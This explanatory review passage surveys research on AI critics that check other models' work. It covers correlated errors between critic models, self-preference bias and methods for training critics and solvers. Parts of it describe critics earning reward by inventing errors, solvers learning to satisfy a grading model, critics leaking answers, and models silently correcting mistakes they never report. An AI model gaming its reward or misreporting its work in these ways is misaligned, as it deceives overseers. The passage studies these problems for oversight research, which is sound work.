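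Du and colleagues express this as a condition. Suppose the critic's advice is as good as the best of m random picks in a share q of rounds, and wastes the round in a share β. The critic can help only if q(m − 1) > β. For example, if its advice is as good as the best of three random picks in 30% of rounds, it gains an average of 0.6 picks per round, so it cannot help if it wastes 60% or more of rounds. Meeting the condition does not guarantee a benefit, and the researchers could not measure q, m or β for real critics.

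The harm shrank with better critics, though not steadily. On six datasets, Ministral-14B stayed within 0.012 of random picking and Claude Haiku 4.5 within 0.006, but the much larger Llama-3.3-70B did worse than random on five of the six, by up to 0.031. The researchers chose these datasets partly because Llama-3.1-8B did badly on them, which may exaggerate the improvement. Most of the harm from Llama-3.1-8B also disappeared in a larger search with 250 options and 20 tries.

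The same call to the model produced both the comment and the next choice, so the experiment cannot show whether the criticism itself was at fault. Tolerating random errors also depends on having a score for every attempt. Tanveer's solver had no score showing that its original answer of 17 was better than 7, so one spurious critique was enough to make it switch.

### Would a stronger critic that explains itself do better?

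The critic in *The Intervention Paradox* was tiny and gave no reasons, so its results are weak evidence about a frontier model that can point to a specific mistake. Vasudev and colleagues also tried a 14-billion-parameter critic, but it predicted failure no better, probably because they had too little varied training data. In another test, they replaced the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent itself, which is a poor substitute for one from an independent critic because the agent had to explain a mistake it may not have made. Qwen's score on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57.0% without a critic, and MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

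*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides closer evidence from a reproduction of a system in which Claude Sonnet 4 reviews a coding agent's work and gives feedback based on a list of common errors. The feedback helped a weak agent but lowered the success rate of a strong one, as the formula would predict if r and d were similar for both.

Their own system shows that a small critic can help a fairly strong agent when its alarms are handled well. A 0.6-billion-parameter critic stopped coding runs that seemed likely to fail. The target was to stop at most a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch after an alarm raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%, but restarting with the old edits available for the agent to inspect or ignore raised it to 71.8%. The agent already succeeded two-thirds of the time without the critic, so intervention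 does not always harm agents that usually succeed, despite the losses on HotPotQA.

Telling a model what to try next may help more than explaining what went wrong. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) warned agents when a software tool had returned a faulty result and listed other tools they could use. Completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In separate tests, removing the list eliminated the gain, while the amount of detail about the fault made no detectable difference. Explanations could matter more for flawed proofs, which rarely come with a list of alternatives.

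Frontier models can also choose the wrong place to intervene. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares restart points by their measured success rates. Restarting at the best measured points would raise success from 44% to 57%. Restarting where GPT-6 Astra placed the failure would lower it by 7 percentage points, and using GPT-5.5's choices would lower it by 8. On failed runs, the models tended to name a point that was too late or none at all. The newest models also recommended restarts in most of the successful runs included as decoys.

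Zhang and Chang (2026) review this literature in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* and caution against assuming that the recovery rate r and the disruption rate d carry over from one setting to another. A stronger critic should raise fewer false alarms, which lowers d, and give more useful advice, which raises r. But if its critiques are also more persuasive, solvers may accept more of the false ones. The ratio of r to d needed for criticism to raise accuracy also increases as solvers improve. For a solver that is wrong 5% of the time, r has to be more than 19 times d.

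## Whether a second model catches what the first one misses

A critic that is accurate overall can still catch few of a solver's errors if it fails on the same problems. Suppose a solver gets 20 of 100 problems wrong, and an equally accurate critic checks each answer by solving the problem itself and comparing results. If the two models' errors are independent, the critic will correctly solve about 16 of the 20 problems the solver got wrong and flag those answers. If both models make the same 20 errors, the critic will approve every wrong answer.

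### How much two critics miss together

The same reasoning applies to adding a second critic. Two critics that each miss 30% of errors will together miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) if their misses are independent. If they fail on the same items, they will together miss nearly 30%, and the second review adds almost nothing. For cases in between, if φ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

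0.09 + 0.21φ.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured how much six AI reviewing systems agreed on which planted errors they caught in astrophysics papers. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. At those correlations, two critics that each miss 30% of errors would both miss between 13% and 20%.

Critics can miss the same errors even if they have no training in common, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose critics miss 10% of easy errors and 50% of hard ones, and there are equally many of each. Each critic then misses 30% of all errors, so if their misses were unrelated, two critics would both miss 9%. But two critics working independently will both miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a classic result by Knight and Leveson, who found that human teams also made correlated mistakes when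 they worked independently.

Independence also leads to more false alarms when a flag from either critic is enough, because each critic adds its own, as happens under the pessimistic rule.

### Do more capable models make the same mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Raw agreement would be misleading, because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The researchers therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

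κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

As with the kappa for olympiad grades, 0 is chance level, which here means the agreement of two independent models with the same accuracies. An older measure of this kind treats any two wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues count only the same wrong answer, and they use the probability that each model gives to every option rather than just its top choice. On questions with n options, the expected agreement is

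p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option. For example, if there are ten options and both averages are 0.6, the expected agreement is about 0.38. An observed agreement of 0.60 would then give a κ of about 0.36.

The researchers sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks. The researchers also had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 models without seeing a reference answer. The judges passed more answers from models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For instance, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from a small model in its own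 family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

These are correlations, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice tests, not written reasoning. The formula also treats all questions as equally hard and all wrong options as equally tempting, so models will look similar merely because the same questions are hard for them. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for how often other models choose each question's wrong options.

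*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong on questions from one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, the figure was 60%. Pairs of accurate models had the most similar errors.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, but less directly. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared models' judgements with those of human readers. Chance-corrected agreement between two models rose from 0.056 for pairs from 2024 to 0.178 for pairs from 2026. However, the study measured agreement in judgements rather than in mistakes. Most of the 2024 models were also open and most of the 2026 models closed, so the study cannot separate the effect of time from that of model type.

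### A different developer is no guarantee

Teams often choose a critic from another developer in the hope that it will be independent of the first model. In a small test with five planted bugs, Zietsman (2026) shows that this can work but can also fail. Each bug broke a professional convention that a reader could not infer from the code. Four critics reviewed each function five times, without a specification.

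One function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the bug in all five runs, but the other three critics never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled the swapped values as the official ones each time. Another function broke a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis, and the four critics missed it in all 20 reviews. Zietsman deliberately chose obscure conventions, so the test does not show how often critics miss the same bug in general.

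Models in larger panels can also all make the same mistake. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions, but to none of 530 maths problems. In one case, all four gave an energy per mole when the official answer was per gram. A critic that looks for disagreement cannot detect these errors.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Replacing the original judge's verdicts with those of a two-stage system raised accuracy by 10.0 points when the system's errors were least like the judge's, and by 3.0 points when they were most alike. The study compared only six systems, but its results suggest that a team should measure whether two critics' errors differ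 instead of assuming they do because the critics come from different developers.

On average, choosing a critic from a different model family still seems to help. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They defined a critic's gain as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the solver's original accuracy. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Critics from other families produced the largest gains and self-review the smallest. Among pairs from different families, critics accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own.

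The strongest reasoning models gained least from self-review. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, so the errors left for the critic had often survived one check by the same model. The choice of solvers may also explain part of the pattern, because a strong model has few errors of its own to correct, while the outside solvers it reviews are weaker on average and make more.

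### Critics and their own wrong answers

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) controlled for differences between solvers. Six open vision-language models answered questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or whether it contains a particular abnormality. The questions came from five datasets. Each model then judged all 20,394 wrong answers, including its own, for a total of 122,364 judgements. The critics all worked in a fresh context with the same prompt, and did not know which model had written the answer.

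A critic may accept its own errors because it accepts nearly everything, or because its errors are plausible. The researchers' statistical model controlled for each critic's general leniency, how convincing each solver's errors were, and differences between questions and datasets. This isolated the extra tendency to accept a wrong answer when the critic had produced it.

The odds ratio compares a critic's odds of accepting its own wrong answers with its odds of accepting other models' wrong answers, so 1 means no difference. If a critic accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers (odds of 1.5 to 1), it would accept 78% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32 and 93% at 8.53. All six odds ratios were well above 1.

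The researchers then tested whether critics favour their own answers in general. They took 1,200 answers, half of them correct, and measured how much more often each critic accepted its own answers than other models' answers. The last two columns of the table show this difference in percentage points.

| Critic | Odds ratio for accepting its own errors | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers |
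|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14 | 13 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36 | 10 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 6 | 13 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13 | 14 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 19 | 5 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18 | 8 |

On average, the models' preference for their own answers was 7.1 points stronger when those answers were wrong (95% confidence interval, 2.2 to 12.0). The researchers conclude that general self-preference cannot fully explain the result. The pattern is less clear for individual models. MedGemma had the highest odds ratio but favoured its right and wrong answers about equally, and Phi-4 seemed to favour its right answers more.

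The critics did not know which model had written an answer, so the cause cannot be favoritism toward a named model. A more likely cause is that a model reads the image the same way twice. The researchers had the models retry 1,503 of the questions they had got wrong, without showing them their old answers. Only 8% of the new answers were right, and about three-quarters repeated the original error or were compatible with it.

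Jin and colleagues got better results from the same models by changing how answers were checked. Their method finds a rival answer, identifies a visible detail that would distinguish it from the original, and has the model look for that detail without seeing either answer. Across the five datasets, the share of wrong answers accepted fell from 73% to 40%, and balanced accuracy rose from 55.5% to 61.2%. However, the share of right answers rejected, calculated from these figures, rose from 16% to 38%. Much of the improvement therefore came from stricter verdicts.

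### Two reviews of 150 planted errors

A team that can run two reviews must choose between using the same critic twice and adding a different one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options on 30 short works in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 and then planted five errors in each, for a total of 150. The critics were Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study ran each of ten set-ups three times on every work, for a total of 900 review sessions.

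One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors (56.7%). Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (adjusted p = 0.006). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third critic raised the total only to 58.0%.

The mixed pair also found slightly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the 29 works for which every review succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points (confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3, adjusted p = 0.184).

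Replacing one of Claude's reviews with one by GPT-5.4 brought in a different critic and possibly a better one. If GPT-5.4 was simply better at finding these errors, two GPT-5.4 reviews should do about as well as the mixed pair, and they nearly did. If the benefit came from combining different models, the mixed pair should do clearly better than both same-model pairs. The results fit either explanation or some of both. An experiment that included several equally capable critics, and also had GPT-5.4 write some of the works, could separate them.

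Two results suggest that the difference between the models had some effect. Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code but much lower on tutorials. A general gap in ability would not explain this pattern, although Song did not test these differences for significance. Also, two Claude sessions had 52% of the errors they found in common, while a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session had 46% in common.

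The two critics still tended to miss the same errors. In the main comparison, Claude found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and together they found 85. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96 together. The counts imply a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses, which is within the range measured on the astrophysics papers.

The study's records are also incomplete. Song audited all 900 sessions before the final analysis and excluded 14 failed calls to outside models and one run of 30 self-reviews. In that run, 92% of the reported findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, so they may not be real model output. The main comparison did not include that run, but its Claude reviews also lack raw output, and Song describes them as unverified.

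The scoring may also have favoured the mixed pair. A program matched the critics' reports to the planted errors partly by comparing keywords with Korean descriptions. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of the errors reported in them. A report could also get credit for naming the right line without identifying the error.

The errors were planted and may not reflect Claude's blind spots, so this is a weak test of whether an outside critic is better at finding a solver's own mistakes. Song reanalysed data in which two older models, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, had checked their own natural errors. Replacing one of the two self-reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus changed recall by only 0.5 points (interval −1.2 to 2.2).

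### Why self-review can look too lenient or too harsh

The medical critics accepted most of their own errors, while Tanveer found that a model reviewing its own olympiad solutions rejected 35% of the correct ones. These results conflict less than they appear to, because a critic can reject a third of its own correct work and still be easier on itself than on other solvers. The medical study compared how critics treated their own errors and those of others. Tanveer did not have the self-reviewing model check other models' work, so it may have been equally harsh on them.

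The tasks also differed in how much they gave critics to question. An olympiad solution has many steps to check, though Tanveer's critics saw only the end of long solutions. The answer to a medical question is often a word or phrase, so the critic has no argument to examine and has to read the image again, which tends to produce the same answer. Lu and colleagues likewise found that critics helped more with maths and logic than with factual recall.

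The prompts may have contributed. Tanveer asked for a written critique with every rejection, whereas the medical critics judged whether a short answer was correct. Even small changes in wording can shift a critic's threshold, and neither study tested the other's prompt.

Models also differ in how they judge their own work. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) had 20 models judge pairs of equally good answers, where one answer in each pair was the judge's own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other answers, and three showed no clear preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers.

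Some apparent self-preference is just difficulty in judging. A model that gets a hard question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) accounts for this by comparing how a judge treats its own answers with how it treats those of a similarly capable model. This correction removed almost all the measured self-preference on a set of competition maths problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed self-preference on MMLU.

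A fresh context cannot explain why Tanveer's result differs from the medical one, because the critic reviewed the work in a separate call in both studies. But a fresh context can matter a great deal in other settings. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same work either in a new conversation or straight after producing it. The models tended to rate the work as more correct and less risky when it was part of their own earlier output. Simply telling a model that it had written the work had little effect.

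The change in context also made the ratings less informative. In a new conversation, ratings of code almost perfectly separated patches that passed their tests from those that failed, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. Ratings rose most for incorrect code. Letting the models reason more did not consistently reduce the effect.

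Song found much less benefit from a fresh session. Claude's average F1 was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the conversation where it had written the work, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference may also have been small because the fresh critic lacked the original request, or because the errors were planted. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was strongest when models rated work they had just produced, and weak or absent when the researchers inserted someone else's work into the conversation as if the model had written it. A developer who tests a self-reviewing critic on a fixed set of examples may therefore miss the leniency it shows toward work it has just produced.

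## Training critics to find more errors and invent fewer

A stricter prompt often just trades missed errors for false alarms. Training can reduce both, but the outcome depends on what the training rewards.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses, a program or another model gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The obvious reward for a critic, one point for each correct verdict, also reinforces spurious criticism whenever it leads to a correct verdict, as in the cosine example.

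In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, OpenAI planted errors in the code it used to train its critic, so that the trainers knew what a critique should mention. DeepSeek instead trained a second model to check whether the errors a critique reports are real.

### A second model that checks the critique

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a model released in November 2025 that writes and criticises proofs. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a broadly sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or serious gap got 0.

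The critic reads a proof without a reference solution, lists the problems and gives a grade. If the expert's grade is s and the critic's is s′, the first version of its reward was

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that the reply followed the required format. A critic could therefore earn full marks on a flawed proof by giving the right grade for invented reasons.

To prevent this, mathematicians also graded the critiques, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those grades. They call its task meta-verification. The second model doesn't have to solve the problem or judge the whole proof. It checks whether each reported error exists, whether the critic describes it accurately, and whether the grade fits the errors reported. A critique scores 0 if all its reported errors are false and 0.5 if only some are. If all are real, it scores 1, or 0.5 if the wording or the grade is off.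 This score, R_meta, multiplies the old reward:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

The table applies both versions to a proof with a fatal error, whose correct grade is 0.

| Critique | Critic's grade | R_score | R_meta | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the fatal error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the fatal error and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reports only an invented error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
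| Reports no errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the second model approves a critique that overlooked a fatal error. Its instructions require this, even if the error is obvious. Meta-verification penalises invented errors, and only R_score penalises missed ones. A critic that reports one fatal error and overlooks three others still gets the full reward, although a solver would need to know about all four.

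With the new reward, the average quality score of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while the critic's grades for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the second model supplied both the reward and the quality scores, so the critic may partly have learned to write what that model scores highly. Shao and colleagues report no human grades for the improved critiques.

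Other teams have adopted the method. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a proof critic that is trained on a similar reward and accepts only proofs that pass all eight of its reviews. This combination reached an F1 of 82.1 on a held-out set, well above the score of GPT-5.5 at very high reasoning effort. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) extends meta-verification to critics of images and reports better results when the critic draws a box around the fault than when it explains the fault in words.

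### Training the proof writer against the critic

Shao and colleagues then used the critic to train a solver, which at first simply earned the grade that the critic gave its proof. They noticed that when the solver wrote a proof and reviewed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore required a self-review with every proof and rewarded both parts:

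R = 0.76 × (critic's grade for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the self-review).

The self-review scores well if its grade matches the critic's and the errors it reports are real. A solver that submits a fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if it accurately describes the flaw and nothing if it calls the proof correct. A sound proof with an accurate self-review earns 1, so the solver does best by finding and fixing its errors before it answers.

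For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It then used selected critiques to revise the best proofs, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 reviews. Mathematicians graded the top proof for each problem. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

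These grades are better evidence about the critic than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96, because they came from people. The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 reviews, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs. If the solver had merely learned to fool the critic, its proofs would have passed the reviews but the mathematicians would have rejected them. However, the three contests had only 24 problems, and the researchers did not train a comparable solver without meta-verification, so its contribution is unknown. They also compared their model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, but they used their own critic as the judge, which favours a solver trained to satisfy it.

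### Extra reviews in place of human labels

As the solver improves, its remaining errors become subtler and experts need longer to find them. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling in three steps:

1. The critic reviews each new proof many times.
2. The second model repeatedly checks every critique that reports an error, and a critique counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid critiques give the lowest grade, that grade becomes the label. If no valid critique reports an error, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard any remaining proofs or send them to experts.

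This method adds a filter for false alarms to the pessimistic rule. In the last two rounds of training, its labels replaced human labels entirely. The researchers say its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figures.

Extra reviews can only reveal errors that the critic detects at least some of the time. If it misses a certain kind of error in every review, the procedure labels the proof sound, and the next round of training rewards the critic for missing that kind of error again.

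### Rewarding a critique for the revision it produces

Another approach is to give the critique to a solver and reward the critic if the revised answer is right. This requires an answer key but no expert to judge the critique.

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) began with a simpler method, fine-tuning, which trained a critic to imitate about 10,000 sample critiques with correct verdicts. On problems from the 2025 AIME, fine-tuning raised the verdict accuracy of a critic based on Qwen2.5-14B from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the solver revised its answers using the critiques, its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The researchers found that many critiques reached a correct verdict through poor reasoning, or pointed to an error without saying how to fix it. Even the verdict accuracy may be less impressive than it looks, because if the test used a representative sample of the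 solver's attempts, a critic that rejected everything would have been right about 86% of the time.

The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning. The critic earned one point for a correct verdict. If it correctly rejected a wrong solution, the solver wrote eight revisions, and the critic earned an additional reward equal to the fraction that were correct. To save money, the researchers added this second reward only after 600 steps of training on verdicts alone. The table shows the solver's percentage accuracy after one round of criticism and revision.

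| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Untrained | 14.5 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Verdict reward, with further training | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The revision reward added only 1.3 to 2.1 points compared with further training on verdicts. Most of the improvement over fine-tuning came from rewarding correct verdicts, perhaps because this taught the critic to check more thoroughly. Its average critique grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 over the full training. With a stronger reasoning model as solver and critic, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 49.1% to 56.3%, but adding the revision reward made no difference on OlympiadBench and slightly lowered accuracy on AIME 2024.

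The stronger critic also reached an F1 of 77.1 on ProcessBench, up from 68.8 before training, although no training label marked which step was wrong. The critic helped its solver less outside mathematics, with gains of 3.1 points on programming problems and 0.6 on GPQA.

Training a critic with only a revision reward can fail. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three such rewards on school arithmetic. The first rewarded a right answer after revision, and the second rewarded the change in correctness from the first answer. Both produced critics that protected right answers but repaired few wrong ones. The two rewards differ only by whether the first answer was right, which the critic cannot change, so similar results are unsurprising. The third gave 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one. It led to more repairs, but also to more right answers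 being made wrong. All three critics got better at judging either right or wrong solutions and worse at judging the other kind.

Their solution was to train the critic in two stages. The first rewards correct verdicts, and the second adds the revision reward while keeping the verdict reward and a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. With Qwen2.5-7B as both solver and critic, accuracy on MATH rose from 45.7% without a critic to 58.4% with the two-stage critic. A critic trained mainly on revisions reached 53.9%. The two-stage critic's verdicts on MATH were correct 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the critic trained mainly on revisions.

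Xi and colleagues also compared criticism with spending more computation on the solver. A solver trained directly by reinforcement learning scored 56.8% with a majority vote over 12 answers, while one answer, one critique and one revision scored 58.4%. This is stronger evidence for criticism than a comparison with a single attempt would be, although the revising solver had also trained on 12,000 examples of revision.

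The gains were smaller with stronger solvers. The same 7B critic raised a 72B solver's accuracy on MATH-500 from 79.1% to 80.3%. Another version of the critic was tested on AIME 2025, where its solver got only 6.7% of the problems right. This critic's verdicts were correct 30.1% of the time, so it must have accepted at least two-thirds of the wrong answers. The fine-tuned critic's verdicts were correct 6.7% of the time, which is what a critic would score by accepting every answer.

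### When the critic gives away the answer

A critic rewarded based on the solver's revision can earn that reward by solving the problem itself and telling the solver the answer. A person reading such a critique would have to decide whether to trust the critic's answer without a specific error to check.

Even without a leak, a solver can correct its answer after useless advice. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o assess 600 critiques that had led to corrected answers, and it judged 3.8% to have the wrong verdict. Jin and colleagues, who used small critics to help train stronger solvers, therefore kept a critique only if the revised answer was right and the critique passed a separate check for relevance and usefulness.

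Tang, Xiang and colleagues tried to prevent leaks by using the teacher-and-student prompt, which forbids giving away the answer, and by removing sample critiques that risked revealing it. But their reinforcement learning reward did not penalise leaks, so these precautions might weaken during training. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) includes a penalty in the reward, though for a model that rewrites questions instead of criticising answers. The rewriter loses reward if its rewrite makes the correct answer much more predictable to another model. The same test could work for critics, but the threshold would have to be set carefully, because a good critique should also make the correct answer somewhat more likely.

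*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) provides evidence that answers without explanations make poor training material. A larger teacher model criticised a smaller student model's wrong solutions, and the student rewrote them from the last reported error onward. The student then trained on these rewrites, with the teacher scoring each word. Its average accuracy on six maths tests was 54.6% when the feedback contained the critique and the correct answer, 53.7% with only the critique, and 48.7% with only the answer. Ordinary training from the teacher, without feedback or rewriting, gave about 50%. The researchers suggest that a student shown only the answer learns to state it without a valid derivation.

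In the version without the answer, the critic still saw the answer key while writing. It was prompted never to reveal the answer, and a filter deleted any comment that contained it, unless the answer already appeared in the student's solution. Such a filter could miss a paraphrase of the answer.

### How many of a critic's claimed errors are real

The same researchers also tested the teacher, Qwen3-4B, without the answer key. They took 85 wrong solutions from a 1.7-billion-parameter student and cut each one off at several points. The teacher had solved each of the problems at least half the time.

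When the teacher had to continue from the student's work, it often followed the student's mistake. Its accuracy was 82% when it started from scratch and 29% when it continued from the latest point where the student's solution was cut off. From that point, 35% of its attempts ended in the student's wrong answer. But when it was asked to list errors in the same partial solutions, 73% to 81% of the errors it reported were real, and this share hardly depended on how well it could continue from the same point. With a smaller student, the share was 77% to 84%. A model can evidently recognise errors in an argument it would otherwise have continued.

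About a fifth to a quarter of the reported errors were still false, even though conditions were fairly favourable because every solution was wrong and the teacher could usually solve the problem. The figures measure the precision of individual objections, not how many errors the teacher missed or how often it would object to a sound solution. Another small model, Qwen3-8B, judged the objections using the answer key, and it also counted steps that only repeated or relied on an earlier error as real errors.

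### Training solvers to keep right answers

Since even a trained critic will raise some false alarms, solvers also need to learn when to ignore criticism. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained solvers on multiple-choice science questions. After each answer, the solver received a standard message that challenged the answer, supported it or neutrally asked the solver to check it. The messages contained no scientific content.

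A reward for the final answer alone treats a repaired answer the same as one that was right all along. The researchers gave each outcome its own reward:

- 1.0 for a repair
- 0.6 for keeping a right answer
- −1.0 for abandoning a right answer
- −0.1 for staying wrong

They kept the last penalty small because a larger one made the solver change too many right answers. The table shows how Qwen3.5-9B's average results over three tests changed as they added each part of the method. Repairs and damage are percentages of all questions.

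| Training | Repairs | Damage | Accuracy after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 2.7 | 45.4 |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.9 | 3.7 | 45.0 |
| Separate rewards for the four outcomes | 7.5 | 3.3 | 50.1 |
| Adjusted weights | 7.3 | 2.2 | 51.2 |
| More weight on the second response | 8.1 | 1.7 | 53.0 |
| Extra model that settles the final answer | 13.5 | 4.6 | 55.6 |

Separate rewards more than doubled repairs of wrong answers, and the full training procedure cut the share of questions where a right answer was made wrong to 1.7%. The extra model raised accuracy further but also raised that share above its original level. It reads the question and the earlier answers and reasons again before choosing, so it probably does more than fix the formatting. A team that cares most about protecting right answers might leave it out.

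The experiment shows that training can make a solver less likely to abandon its answer when challenged without a reason. It does not show that the solver can reject a specific but false objection, such as the appeal to the nine-point circle that misled Tanveer's solver.

### Errors that models correct silently

A model may also detect errors without reporting them. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning a model writes before its answer, then let the model continue. On school arithmetic, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 finished their reasoning with a wrong conclusion but then gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the mistake in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B did so more often. The recoveries persisted on newly written problems, so memorised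 answers do not fully explain them.

Silent recovery was rare when the models made their own mistakes. By the paper's figures, it happened in about 5% to 11% of the arithmetic problems where a model's unaltered reasoning reached a wrong conclusion. One likely reason is that models make their own mistakes on problems they find hard, while many of the inserted mistakes were in problems they could solve.

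To look for the internal signal behind these recoveries, the researchers recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, while the models wrote their final answers. They subtracted the average activations for ordinary right answers from the average for silent recoveries. They call the resulting direction in activation space the critique vector. Adding the vector to a model's activations, known as steering, strengthens the associated behaviour, and subtracting the vector weakens that behaviour.

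Steering raised the share of errors that the models found on ProcessBench by about 5%. On arithmetic problems with inserted errors, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, while steering in the opposite direction lowered it to just over 50%. This is good evidence that the vector affects error correction. But steering also made Qwen3-4B reject more sound solutions, so some of the gain in detection may come from objecting more readily.

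Gains were modest and uneven on problems without inserted errors. No model solved more than two additional problems on either 30-problem AIME test, and one model lost a point on school arithmetic. Qwen3-4B rose from 57.7% to 62.9% on the arithmetic benchmark, but this gain is hard to interpret because the model scored about 96% on the same benchmark elsewhere in the paper.

### When the solver learns to satisfy the critic

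Most of these training gains come from tasks with an answer key or expert grades. Xi and colleagues also tried their method on news summaries, which have no single right answer, and used a separate model to score them. After training, the critic predicted those scores much better, and revised summaries scored higher. But the scoring model had also provided the training reward, so the test does not show that people would prefer the revised summaries.

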